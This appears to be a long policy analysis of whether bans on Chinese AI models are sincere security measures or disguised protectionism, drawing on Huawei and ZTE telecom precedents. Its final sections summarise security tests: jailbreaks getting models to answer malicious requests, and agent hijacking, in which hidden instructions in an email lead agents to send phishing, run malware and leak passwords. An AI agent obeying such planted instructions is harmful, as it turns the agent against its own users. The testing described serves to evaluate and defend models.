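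Some customers may turn to China instead. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, observes that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another, and Beijing has since given Europeans reason to worry. According to The Wire China (2026), Reuters revealed in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API.

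If the draft took effect, a foreign customer might keep the hosted service but lose access to future weights. No government can recall weights already downloaded, so the old model would keep working, though its user would gradually fall behind as newer ones came out. Fear of a sudden cut-off is therefore a good reason to limit hosted services in critical systems but a poor reason to ban downloaded weights. Such a ban would also cause the loss it was meant to prevent, since American users would lose access to new Chinese models by Washington's decision instead of Beijing's.

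### What a ban costs compared with a subsidy

Even if a country needs its own developers, a ban may be an expensive way to keep them. Under what trade economists call the targeting principle, a government should choose the policy that acts most directly on its aim. Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan applied this principle in 1969 to aims such as defence. If the aim is domestic production, the government should subsidize production, because an import barrier also raises the price for everyone who uses the product. Adam Smith had suggested something similar for sailcloth and gunpowder, whose British makers received payments from the state.

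Suppose Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens, and at that price a country uses 100 trillion tokens a year. Domestic developers supply 20 trillion of them. Their costs rise as they expand, so they would supply 60 trillion only at $3 per million, and at that price users would want just 60 trillion in total. The government decides it needs domestic output of 60 trillion. It can ban the Chinese models, which pushes the price up to $3, or it can pay domestic developers $2 for every million tokens they sell at $1.

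| | Free imports | Ban | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to users, per million tokens | $1 | $3 | $1 |
| Domestic output, trillion tokens | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Total use, trillion tokens | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Loss to users | – | $160 million | none |
| Cost to taxpayers | – | none | $120 million |
| Gain to domestic developers | – | $80 million | $80 million |
| Net loss to the country | – | $80 million | $40 million |

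Both policies produce the same domestic output and the same gain for developers. Both also waste $40 million, because the extra 40 trillion domestic tokens cost an average of $2 per million to produce and the country could have imported them for $1. The ban wastes another $40 million because users give up 40 trillion tokens that were worth more to them than the import price.

The comparison depends heavily on how much capacity the country needs. If it needed only 40 trillion tokens, a subsidy of $1 would be enough, at a net loss of $10 million, while the ban would still cost $80 million. The example also assumes that domestic developers compete. A single protected company with the same costs would make the most profit by selling only 40 trillion tokens at $4, so the ban would fall short of the 60 trillion target.

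A real government would probably care less about tokens sold than about the ability to train good models. In that case, the principle favours paying directly for researchers, computing power or new open models.

Bans can cause other harms. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models with the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation at home, while Chinese cars rapidly gained ground in other countries.

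### When a barrier may work better

The subsidy needs $120 million of public money, and taxes discourage some useful work and investment. In the example, the ban becomes the cheaper policy if each dollar of tax causes more than about 33 cents of this damage. A government that cannot raise the money may have no choice but the ban. But if 40 trillion tokens were enough, the damage would have to exceed $1.75 per dollar of tax before the ban became cheaper.

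The principle may also fail when developers can improve only by having users. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. A subsidy can often win users for domestic models by lowering the price, but that may not be enough if the foreign weights are free and programmers prefer the model that already has the most tools and adaptations. A temporary ban could then give domestic developers users they would not otherwise get.

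This argument is weaker for open models than it first appears. A developer learns little from a company that runs its weights privately. Luong's loop works largely through adapted models and methods that people publish, which American developers can use too. Luong also describes a second loop, in which factories and robots generate valuable data as they use AI. Much of that data comes from factories in China, which an American ban would not affect.

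A barrier is also the right choice when the aim is to reduce reliance on imports. In the example, users still import 40 trillion tokens under the subsidy, so a cut-off would still hurt them. A rule barring hospitals and power companies from relying on a foreign hosted service without a tested replacement would address this risk directly. It could leave everyone else free to buy the cheaper model.

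### Signs of a sincere dependence claim

Almost any industry can claim to be vital, so an inspector needs a way to tell serious claims of dependence from convenient ones. The economics suggests four signs.

- The claim names the capacity the country needs, and how much of it. When the US Defense Secretary wrote in 2018 that the military needed about 3% of American steel production, he gave officials a figure against which they could judge the tariffs.
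- The government accepts allied suppliers. A reliable ally's developer reduces dependence on a rival just as a domestic one does, but it competes with domestic firms, so a government that mainly wanted to protect those firms would try to keep it out.
- The restriction comes with investment or stockpiles. A ban by itself raises domestic firms' profits without requiring them to build anything. A stockpile of AI would consist of stored weights and the chips to run them, and for Kimi K3 Moonshot recommends at least 64.
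- The restriction has an end date, or a review tied to the stated capacity. Protection that successfully builds up an industry should eventually become unnecessary.

None of these signs is conclusive. Companies lobby for subsidies as well as bans, so public investment may also be a favour to them. A sincere government may be unable to set an end date if it expects the rivalry to last for decades. But a claim with none of the four signs is much more likely to come from a government that wants protection for its own sake.

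### American concern about Chinese open models

The American claim is weakest on how much domestic capacity the country needs. The Free Press gives the size of the investment at risk, but that figure doesn't show how much capacity is needed. Another article in Just Security discusses whether the United States will remain the central platform for AI worldwide, an aim that no particular amount of capacity would satisfy. The same article expresses doubt that restricting the spread of models will achieve it. A usable claim might be that the country needs two domestic developers whose open models are no more than six months behind the best Chinese ones.

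The claim holds up better when judged by how allied suppliers are treated, as long as any restriction covers only Chinese models. French open models could then still compete for the same customers, which a government acting purely for American developers would have little reason to want.

Domestic alternatives also have some support. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American response that combines procurement bans and technical defences against distillation with efforts to strengthen open-weight development at home. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Remler's six recommendations are mainly testing, warnings and cooperation with allies, and none is a ban. A general ban justified by displacement would have no natural end, because cheap competition would return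 as soon as the government lifted it.

### European concern about American models

European governments can point to an actual cut-off, and so far they have responded mainly by spending. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, partly for large computing centres. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. These programmes set amounts and dates, but a target for computing capacity doesn't show how much hospitals or cyber defenders would need in a cut-off. Neither programme keeps American models off the market.

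Woodward and Rogoyski help narrow the case for a strong home industry. They conclude that states with little existing capability cannot realistically train models that match the leaders', but could run capable models for government and critical infrastructure on domestic machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. A ban would work against this advice by removing a supplier. American pressure on allies to give up Chinese weights would likewise leave those allies more dependent on the United States.

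The test of whether a state accepts allied suppliers is harder to apply here, because the ally is the state that cut off access. A European agency that avoids American models in critical systems may have a sincere security motive. Its treatment of a Canadian or Japanese developer would be better evidence of its motive. European programmes still import their chips. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks worldwide involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. These imports and partnerships are hard to reconcile with simple protectionism, but they also mean that much of the dependence has moved from models to chips and cloud services.

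Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Europeans kept using GPS as well.

### Making the claim openly

A government that fears dependence can say so and ask for industrial policy. This is open protection, and voters can judge whether the domestic capacity is worth the price. A subsidy makes that judgment easier because its cost appears in a budget. The $160 million that users lose under the ban in the example would not appear in any public account, so officials who propose a ban should publish an estimate of users' losses.

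Evidence of spying cannot support a claim about dependence on foreign AI. If inspectors proved that a Chinese model had no backdoor and sent no data abroad, the espionage case against it would fail, but the fear of dependence would remain and might grow, because more companies would adopt the model. Proof that a hosted service leaks data is a reason to restrict that service even in a country with no AI industry to protect. Officials who cite leaks to justify a ban on model weights that run offline, when what they want is more customers for domestic developers, are practising disguised protectionism even if they sincerely believe the country needs those developers.

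A government also needs much less secrecy to support a claim about dependence than one about espionage. Prices, market shares and the number of domestic developers are mostly public, and a government can usually say how much computing capacity it wants without exposing an intelligence source. Secrecy is therefore a weak justification for refusing to publish these figures.

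## What the bans on Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment show

Before any government restricted a foreign AI model, many had to decide whether the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE could supply their mobile networks. Officials who wanted to exclude them argued that Beijing could use the equipment to listen in on calls or shut a network down. China and the companies answered that security was an excuse for discrimination. Most of these decisions are several years old, so researchers can now compare what each government knew, which manufacturers gained and what removing the equipment cost.

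### Countries with and without a manufacturer to protect

If governments had banned Huawei mainly to protect domestic industry, the few countries with a large maker of mobile network equipment should have acted first and imposed the strictest bans. American manufacturers had left the business by 2011, after Lucent merged with a French company and Motorola sold its network division.

| Country | Large domestic maker | Main restriction on 5G equipment | Main public reason |
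|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | None | Exclusion, August 2018 | Suppliers may have to obey a foreign government |
| United States | None | Ban on federal purchases, August 2018; ban on subsidised purchases, November 2019 | Chinese state influence over the companies |
| United Kingdom | None | Cap, January 2020; ban, July 2020 | Supplier risk, then the effects of US chip sanctions |
| Sweden | Ericsson | Ban, October 2020 | Assessments by the armed forces and the Security Service |
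| Finland | Nokia | Law allowing removal from critical parts of networks, December 2020 | National security, with no company named |
| South Korea | Samsung | No ban | – |

Countries banned the equipment in nearly the reverse of the order that protectionism would predict. Australia acted first and had no manufacturer to shield. Its ban also reduced competition at home, because the company TPG gave up building a new mobile network in January 2019 and blamed the loss of Huawei as a supplier. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the question at Australia's signals intelligence agency, later said his team asked what it could do to another country's network if it had the legal power to direct the equipment supplier, and whether anyone could stop it. The team looked for safeguards that would make Huawei's equipment safe enough and found none. Gilding is defending his own work, but he describes the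 process a sincere government would follow, since officials considered less restrictive alternatives and rejected them because they would not stop the attack.

Sweden is the harder case because Ericsson had an obvious commercial interest. Huawei had been winning contracts in Ericsson's home market for years, including one for a national 4G network reported in IceNews' *Chinese Huawei wins Swedish 4G network deal from Ericsson* (2009). But Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, publicly criticised the Swedish ban and, according to the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, texted the trade minister to press for changes to it. Ericsson sold a lot of equipment in China and feared retaliation. In July 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile cut Ericsson's share of a large 5G contract to about 2%, from about 11% in the previous round. Ericsson had reason to oppose Sweden's ban even though it could still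 profit from other countries' bans and had reason to welcome those. Its opposition is strong evidence that it did not bring about the Swedish ban.

The comparison is limited because the United States had commercial interests beyond selling base stations. In February 2020 its attorney general, William Barr, suggested that Americans and their allies take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson. His argument was about dependence rather than espionage. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence closely, all came to restrict Huawei, and none has a large manufacturer of telecom equipment. This is evidence against protecting domestic manufacturers as the motive, but it doesn't show whether the five countries acted on the same secret evidence or the smaller ones followed Washington.

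### Flaws, malice and jurisdiction

Public arguments about Huawei often treated three kinds of evidence as one. Evidence of a flaw shows that the equipment has a weakness an attacker could exploit, but not who the attacker might be or how the weakness got there. Evidence of malice shows that someone put the weakness there on purpose, or that the supplier used its access to spy or sabotage. Evidence of jurisdiction shows that a foreign state could order the supplier to help, whether or not it has.

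Flaws, malice and jurisdiction justify different measures. A supplier can repair a flaw, so a government that relies on flaws should be able to state what change would get the restriction lifted (a cure condition). It should also test other suppliers' products, since a weakness in Nokia's code is just as useful to a Chinese hacker. Proof of malice justifies exclusion almost by itself, because nobody can trust the supplier's repairs. Jurisdiction can justify exclusion before any incident, but the supplier cannot cure it without moving to another country or changing its owners. Jurisdiction also applies equally to every company under the same law, so a government that relies on it has to explain why it restricts only the most successful ones.

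The public evidence that Huawei acted maliciously is thin and contested. Robert O'Brien, then the US national security adviser, said in February 2020 that Huawei could secretly access sensitive information in systems it maintained and sold. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 intrusion to a Huawei software update containing malicious code. Huawei denied wrongdoing in both cases, and neither government published its evidence.

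In November 2026, an American jury found Huawei guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets, of bank fraud and of conspiring to break US sanctions, but cleared it of the most serious charge, that it had operated as a criminal organisation, according to Evertiq's *Huawei fälls för stöld av affärshemligheter, men frias från huvudanklagelsen* (2026). The verdict is a good reason to doubt the company's assurances. But it doesn't show that Huawei put a backdoor in a network for the Chinese state, because a company can steal technology and evade sanctions purely for profit.

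### What the British inspectors found

Britain has the fullest public record of flaws. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and an outside auditor checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

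The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* covers 2019, when the centre completed 42 product evaluations and ended the year with 39 staff. Inspectors found many basic errors, including default passwords, weak cryptography and memory faults in parts of the software that anyone on the network could reach. Huawei's programmers were still breaking the company's own rules for secure code. In one case, inspectors found critical weaknesses in fixed-line equipment, and British operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei repaired the weaknesses but introduced another major fault, and the NCSC then required it to rewrite the code.

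The inspectors spent much of their effort identifying the software they had to inspect. Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and Huawei's updates often replaced a large part of a product, so the inspectors had to analyse each version separately. They also had to confirm that the software in the network came from the source code they had read, by building the program from that code themselves and comparing the result with the version the operator had installed. They had done this for eight product builds, each time as a special project.

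The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term. It had said the same a year earlier, and Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* describes a later report of considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software quality over three years. According to the report for 2019, the NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and as far as it knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain.

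The finding that the defects did not appear malicious is credible because it weakened the case for a ban. An agency seeking an excuse for one could have called the defects suspicious and let the public assume the worst. The board also adopted the report unanimously, so its Huawei member agreed to a document that called the company's defects "serious and systematic". But inspection could not completely rule out malice, since a spy who wanted deniable access would choose a weakness that looked like a mistake.

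The record also lacks a comparison, because Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much worse Huawei's code was than the code that replaced it. A government may reasonably inspect the supplier it fears most, but if it then bans that supplier for the flaws it found, it has judged one company by a test that the others never had to take.

The flaws were not the reason Britain banned Huawei. In the same report, the NCSC still described inspection and oversight as the best way to manage the risk, and treated the discovery of defects as a sign that the system worked.

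### From a cap to a ban in six months

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of 5G networks, the part that directs traffic, and away from sensitive sites. Elsewhere, the company could supply up to 35% of the equipment. The cap was a less restrictive alternative to a ban. The government accepted that a hostile state might one day use Huawei's equipment, and the cap limited how much damage that could do.

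In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American tools or software to make chips Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components whose security the agency could not vouch for. On 14 July British ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this, together with the earlier cap on Huawei equipment, to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

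The inspectors' work in 2019 supports the official reason for the ban. After an earlier round of American sanctions, Huawei began replacing American components, and the centre started examining the modified products late that year. The centre expected to spend more staff time on hardware, which might limit how many products Britain could use. One old operating system in British networks also became harder to support because its supplier was subject to the sanctions. The board had no part in the decision and published these findings afterwards, in September 2020, but the problems predated the ban.

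Britain also faced political pressure to impose a ban. American officials had lobbied it for months, members of the governing party were threatening to rebel in Parliament, and President Trump took personal credit on the day of the announcement. The official reason, that chip sanctions raised doubts about Huawei's future chips, is a good reason to stop buying new equipment. It is a weaker reason to remove 5G equipment that already contained older, tested chips, though such equipment still needs spare parts and updates. The order also left Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place. Protection of a British manufacturer does not explain the purchase ban or the removal. The chip sanctions explain the purchase ban better than they explain the removal, and pressure from Washington and Parliament is a plausible additional cause of the removal.

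An American trade measure made Huawei's equipment harder to trust, and an ally then banned the equipment for that reason. The risk was real, but it came from the American measure, not from Chinese conduct. Anyone who judges a restriction by the risk it cites could miss where that risk came from.

### The cost of removal in the United States

Congress passed a law in March 2020 that required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, to publish a list of equipment that threatens national security and to help small operators replace that equipment. According to *FCC Warns Anew Against Chinese Communications Gear Posing National Security Risks* (McMiler, 2025), this Covered List includes Huawei, ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the American subsidiaries of several Chinese operators. It also includes the Russian company Kaspersky. In October 2025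 the FCC said online retailers had removed millions of listings for unauthorised devices, including Huawei smartwatches.

Rural operators had bought most of the Chinese network equipment because it was cheap. In September 2020 the FCC estimated that replacing it would cost $1.8 billion, of which about $1.6 billion looked eligible for federal money. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December and opened the programme to larger operators. By 2022 operators had asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved $4.98 billion, roughly three times the original eligible estimate. Part of the increase came from the wider eligibility rather than from forecasting error. The FCC could pay only about 40 cents of each approved dollar until Congress covered the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

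Paying for removal is some evidence of a sincere motive, because the money went largely to foreign manufacturers and governments seldom spend billions on threats they have invented. But the four-year delay is hard to reconcile with how serious the government said the threat was. Some operators kept the Chinese equipment running, including near military sites, because they could not afford to replace it. Although the delay may only reflect the usual difficulty of getting money from Congress, it suggests that most legislators considered the danger serious but not urgent.

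In 2026 the FCC went beyond named companies and restricted new foreign-made consumer routers. Chan reports that it also barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, a move observers saw as aimed at China. Rules based on where a product is made are harder to justify by pointing to Chinese law. Chinese intelligence agencies have no legal power over a Japanese company that builds robots in Japan, so the fear that justified the ban on Huawei gives little reason to exclude that company. Officials might reply that products assembled in allied countries contain Chinese parts, or that the United States needs its own factories. A rule about parts would better address the first concern. The second is a claim about industrial dependence, which officials should support with evidence about capacity.

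### ZTE and the bargaining test

The 2018 ban on supplying ZTE is the best-known case of an American security measure becoming part of a trade negotiation. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business quickly, because too many jobs in China were at risk. The next day he linked the case to "the larger trade deal" the two countries were negotiating. The Commerce Department agreed in June to lift the ban and did so in July.

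The case suggests that if a government gives up a measure in return for commercial concessions, the measure is poor evidence of a grave threat. Officials who believe that a product would let an enemy disable the country's networks will rarely trade away that protection for farm exports, while officials who see the measure as leverage will readily do so. Suppose a government facing a grave threat would make such a trade one time in ten, and a government using the threat as leverage would make it one time in two. The trade is then five times as likely under the leverage explanation, so someone who was 90% confident that the threat was grave should become about 64% confident.

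The test gives a narrower result for ZTE than critics often claim. The supply ban punished the company for breaking export rules and lying about it, so lifting the ban reveals little about the safety of ZTE's equipment. That same summer, Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment, and the settlement did not change this. The supply ban was also a poor way to protect American industry, because American chipmakers lost a customer. The case shows that a president may use a security or enforcement measure as leverage, a motive separate from both security and protectionism.

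In May 2019, a week after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, Trump called the company very dangerous from a military standpoint and said that a trade deal might include it. His willingness to bargain weakens the claim that he considered the danger overriding. But the trade agreement of January 2020 left Huawei on the list, and four months later the administration tightened the chip rules. China badly wanted the listing removed, so the fact that it survived the negotiations is evidence that someone with influence took the threat seriously.

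Defenders of such bargains can reasonably reply that governments often trade security for other benefits, and that arms control treaties consist mostly of such trades. If a risk is real but moderate, a government may sensibly accept it in return for something worth more, including a concession that improves security elsewhere. The bargain may also reduce the original risk. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the United States for ten years. These terms dealt with the misconduct behind the penalty.

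The reply is convincing when officials can say which risk remained after the deal and why the gain was worth it. It doesn't help a government that had called the threat intolerable, because no trade concession, such as soybean purchases, could justify accepting an intolerable threat. The test therefore shows only how grave the officials who made the trade thought the threat was. A president may bargain away a measure that the intelligence agencies sincerely proposed. The same caution applies to reports that Washington held back the blacklisting of Chinese AI companies during trade talks.

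### Europe's unfinished rules

European governments agreed in January 2020 on a "5G toolbox", a set of voluntary measures that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers. About ten EU member states excluded Huawei and ZTE with the European Commission's support, according to the news service Agence Europe. The stated reason was the companies' exposure to "highly intrusive third-country national intelligence and data security laws".

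The protectionism charge is stronger against the European Union than against Australia, because Ericsson and Nokia, which stand to gain most from bans, are both European. But if helping them had been the deciding motive, more governments than the ten that acted would probably have done so. Spain awarded Huawei contracts in 2025 for systems that store court-ordered wiretaps. Every member state faced the same Chinese law, so their responses must have differed because of how they judged the risk, what removal would cost them and how much they valued relations with China.

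In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the voluntary approach with binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) says the rules would cover non-technical risks, such as a foreign state's influence over a supplier. Under the original proposal, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then classify companies under that country's control as high-risk. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that these companies would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement. Operators in any critical sector might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully.

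Member states objected to the proposed power to designate countries as cyber security risks, arguing that national security is their own responsibility. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that they had dropped the power by the end of November, though Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the power could have applied to any country outside the EU but that China was the expected target. Unlike a rule for a whole country, which treats harmless suppliers the same as risky ones, a rule for individual suppliers lets officials examine the actual risk. It also lets them favour European companies by singling out the rival those companies fear most.

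The timetable and the cost are also in dispute. The Commission wanted operators to remove high-risk equipment within 36 months, while governments prefer a deadline that depends on the risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*, reports that the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, puts the cost of replacement at €40 billion, about four times the Commission's figure. Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* gives the GSMA's estimate as €35 billion and cites a trade journalist, Iain Morris, who calls the GSMA a poor source because Huawei is one of its main funders. Huawei says it had no part in the study, and Morris accepts that the figure may still be right. The rules are not final. The European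 Parliament's industry committee plans to vote in January 2027, before the full Parliament does, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (2026).

Three legal disputes bear on what a government must show and who pays:

- Huawei began arbitration against Sweden in January 2022 under an investment treaty between Sweden and China. It claims that Sweden discriminated against it, as Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022) reports. The tribunal held its hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), but no award had become public two years later.
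- The Estonian operator Elisa Eesti challenged a refusal to let it use Huawei equipment, and an Estonian court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) summarises advice to the judges that a state may exclude equipment because of its manufacturer. The state cannot rely on "a general suspicion", however, and must assess how the operator would use the equipment. The Court has yet to rule.
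- In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network company TDC NET about $12 million. It found that the removal of Huawei equipment had gone beyond regulation, according to Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, removal.

Under the Advocate General's opinion in the Estonian case, Chinese law would be a legitimate reason to treat Huawei differently from Ericsson, but officials would still have to connect it with a particular use of the equipment. The Advocate General also thought that operators are normally not entitled to compensation unless the burden on them is disproportionately heavy. If the Court agrees, operators and their customers will bear most of the cost of European bans, and governments will have less reason to take that cost into account.

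### Where AI models resemble telecom equipment

A hosted AI service poses much the same risk as Huawei's equipment, and in some respects a greater one. The developer can change the model at any time without telling the user, and it receives the user's data in normal operation, whereas Huawei would have had to extract data from a customer's network. If being under Chinese jurisdiction is a good reason to keep a supplier out of a network core, it is at least as good a reason to keep confidential government documents off a Chinese chatbot.

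Downloaded weights differ from telecom equipment mainly in that they don't depend on their maker. A base station needs Huawei's updates for years, and each one is a new opportunity to insert something harmful. This dependence is why the American chip sanctions mattered so much to Britain, since they affected products and repairs that Huawei had not yet delivered. Downloaded weights need no such updates, and a checksum, a short number computed from the file, confirms that the copy in use is identical to the one that inspectors tested. HCSEC needed a special project for each Huawei product to confirm the same thing.

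Inspecting the contents is harder, however. HCSEC's staff could read Huawei's source code and still gave only limited assurance after nine years. A model's weights are harder to check than source code. A backdoor in them could do harm even if the model runs on an isolated machine, because a model that writes software could put a weakness into code that its users then install elsewhere.

The British inspections of Huawei also suggest how to make tests of AI models more informative. A government could require the developer to fund an inspection centre with cleared staff and independent auditors, as Huawei did, and publish the results each year. It should also run the same tests on domestic models, because the British reports describe Huawei's faults over hundreds of pages without showing how a competitor would have performed.

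Replacement costs give governments less reason to act early against AI models than they had with 5G. Operators keep network equipment for a decade or more, so a government that waited for proof of sabotage would have faced a bill like that of the United States, where the equipment stayed in place while Congress argued about funding. A company that reaches a model through a standard programming interface can often switch to another within days. Waiting for better evidence is therefore cheaper, as long as companies can still switch. It becomes more expensive when they adapt a model's weights to their own work or build them into products.

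Telecom equipment also differs from most AI models in whom it puts at risk. A phone company's customers do not choose the equipment that carries their calls, and a network failure can stop ambulances and banks that never dealt with Huawei. Most uses of an AI model mainly put the organisation that chose it at risk, which weakens the case for a market-wide ban. The telecom precedent applies more strongly when a model runs a power grid or handles other people's medical records, because the people at risk did not choose the supplier.

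## Technical evidence that a foreign model is dangerous

Testers mostly give a model tasks and record what it does, because nobody can read its weights the way the British inspectors read Huawei's source code. Government agencies and security companies have published many such tests of Chinese models since early 2025, and officials cite them as reasons for restrictions. But a weakness in a Chinese model supports a rule against Chinese models only if comparable domestic models do not have it too.

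### How each risk reaches the user

Six risks come up repeatedly in the case against foreign models. All six depend on how someone uses the model, but only some depend on where its developer is based.

| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Another company hosts it | User runs the weights locally | Does foreign origin matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign state | Yes | Depends on the host's contract | No, unless the model can send data out itself | Yes |
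| Flaws in the developer's app | Yes | No | No | Only if deliberate |
| Hidden behaviour planted in the weights | Yes, and the developer can add more at any time | Yes, but fixed in each version | Yes, but fixed in each version | Yes, because it affects who might plant it |
| Slanted output | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user retrains the model | Yes |
| Weak refusal of harmful requests | Yes, though the developer can add filters | Yes, though the host can add filters | Yes, and the user can remove refusals altogether | No |
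| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if political training or planting causes it |

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, invites doubters to run DeepSeek's weights on their own machine with a network monitor and see that no data leaves it. Hartford is right about a model that only answers questions. But an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, can send data out from any machine if an attacker tricks it, and the attacker doesn't need any link to the developer.

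### The app analysis behind the American order

The order that excludes DeepSeek from American civilian agencies is mainly about data. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), it relies on the location of the company's servers and the reach of Chinese law. Its footnotes cite DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order makes no finding about the model weights and states only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

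NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that checks mobile apps for its clients, analysed the DeepSeek app and reported in February that it transmitted data insecurely, had encryption keys written into its code, shared data with third parties such as ByteDance, and stored and analysed data in China. The app had switched off an iPhone protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. The University of Waterloo's IT department independently confirmed the lack of transport encryption (*DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses*, 2025).

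Pixel Envy's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS* observes that NowSecure's most pressing concerns about the DeepSeek app have little to do with its country of origin. Anyone on the same network can intercept unencrypted data, regardless of who wrote the app. AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers* quotes NowSecure's co-founder, Andrew Hoog, as saying that DeepSeek had neglected basic practices "either intentionally or unintentionally", so the analysis is evidence of flaws but not of malice. Storage in China and sharing with ByteDance do depend on origin, and would remain a concern even if DeepSeek fixed every flaw.

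The analysis was also more than 17 months old when the department issued its order in July 2026. A developer can repair an app within days, so officials who rely on such flaws should test the current version. NowSecure suggested that users who wanted DeepSeek's model could run it on their own machines or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. Its evidence is about the app and DeepSeek's own hosted service, so it is not a reason to avoid the model's weights.

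### Refusals and hijacking in CAISI's tests

The most widely quoted results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

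One test used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on American frontier models. The published summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

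The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company can't establish that about foreign AI in general, and Lutnick's department promotes American AI as well as testing its rivals. Still, CAISI has since published results that don't help promote American AI. Its 2025 report said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

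CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) weakens the generalisation further. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, using the most effective one for each kind of situation, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build working attacks on software flaws when the request didn't sound malicious, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

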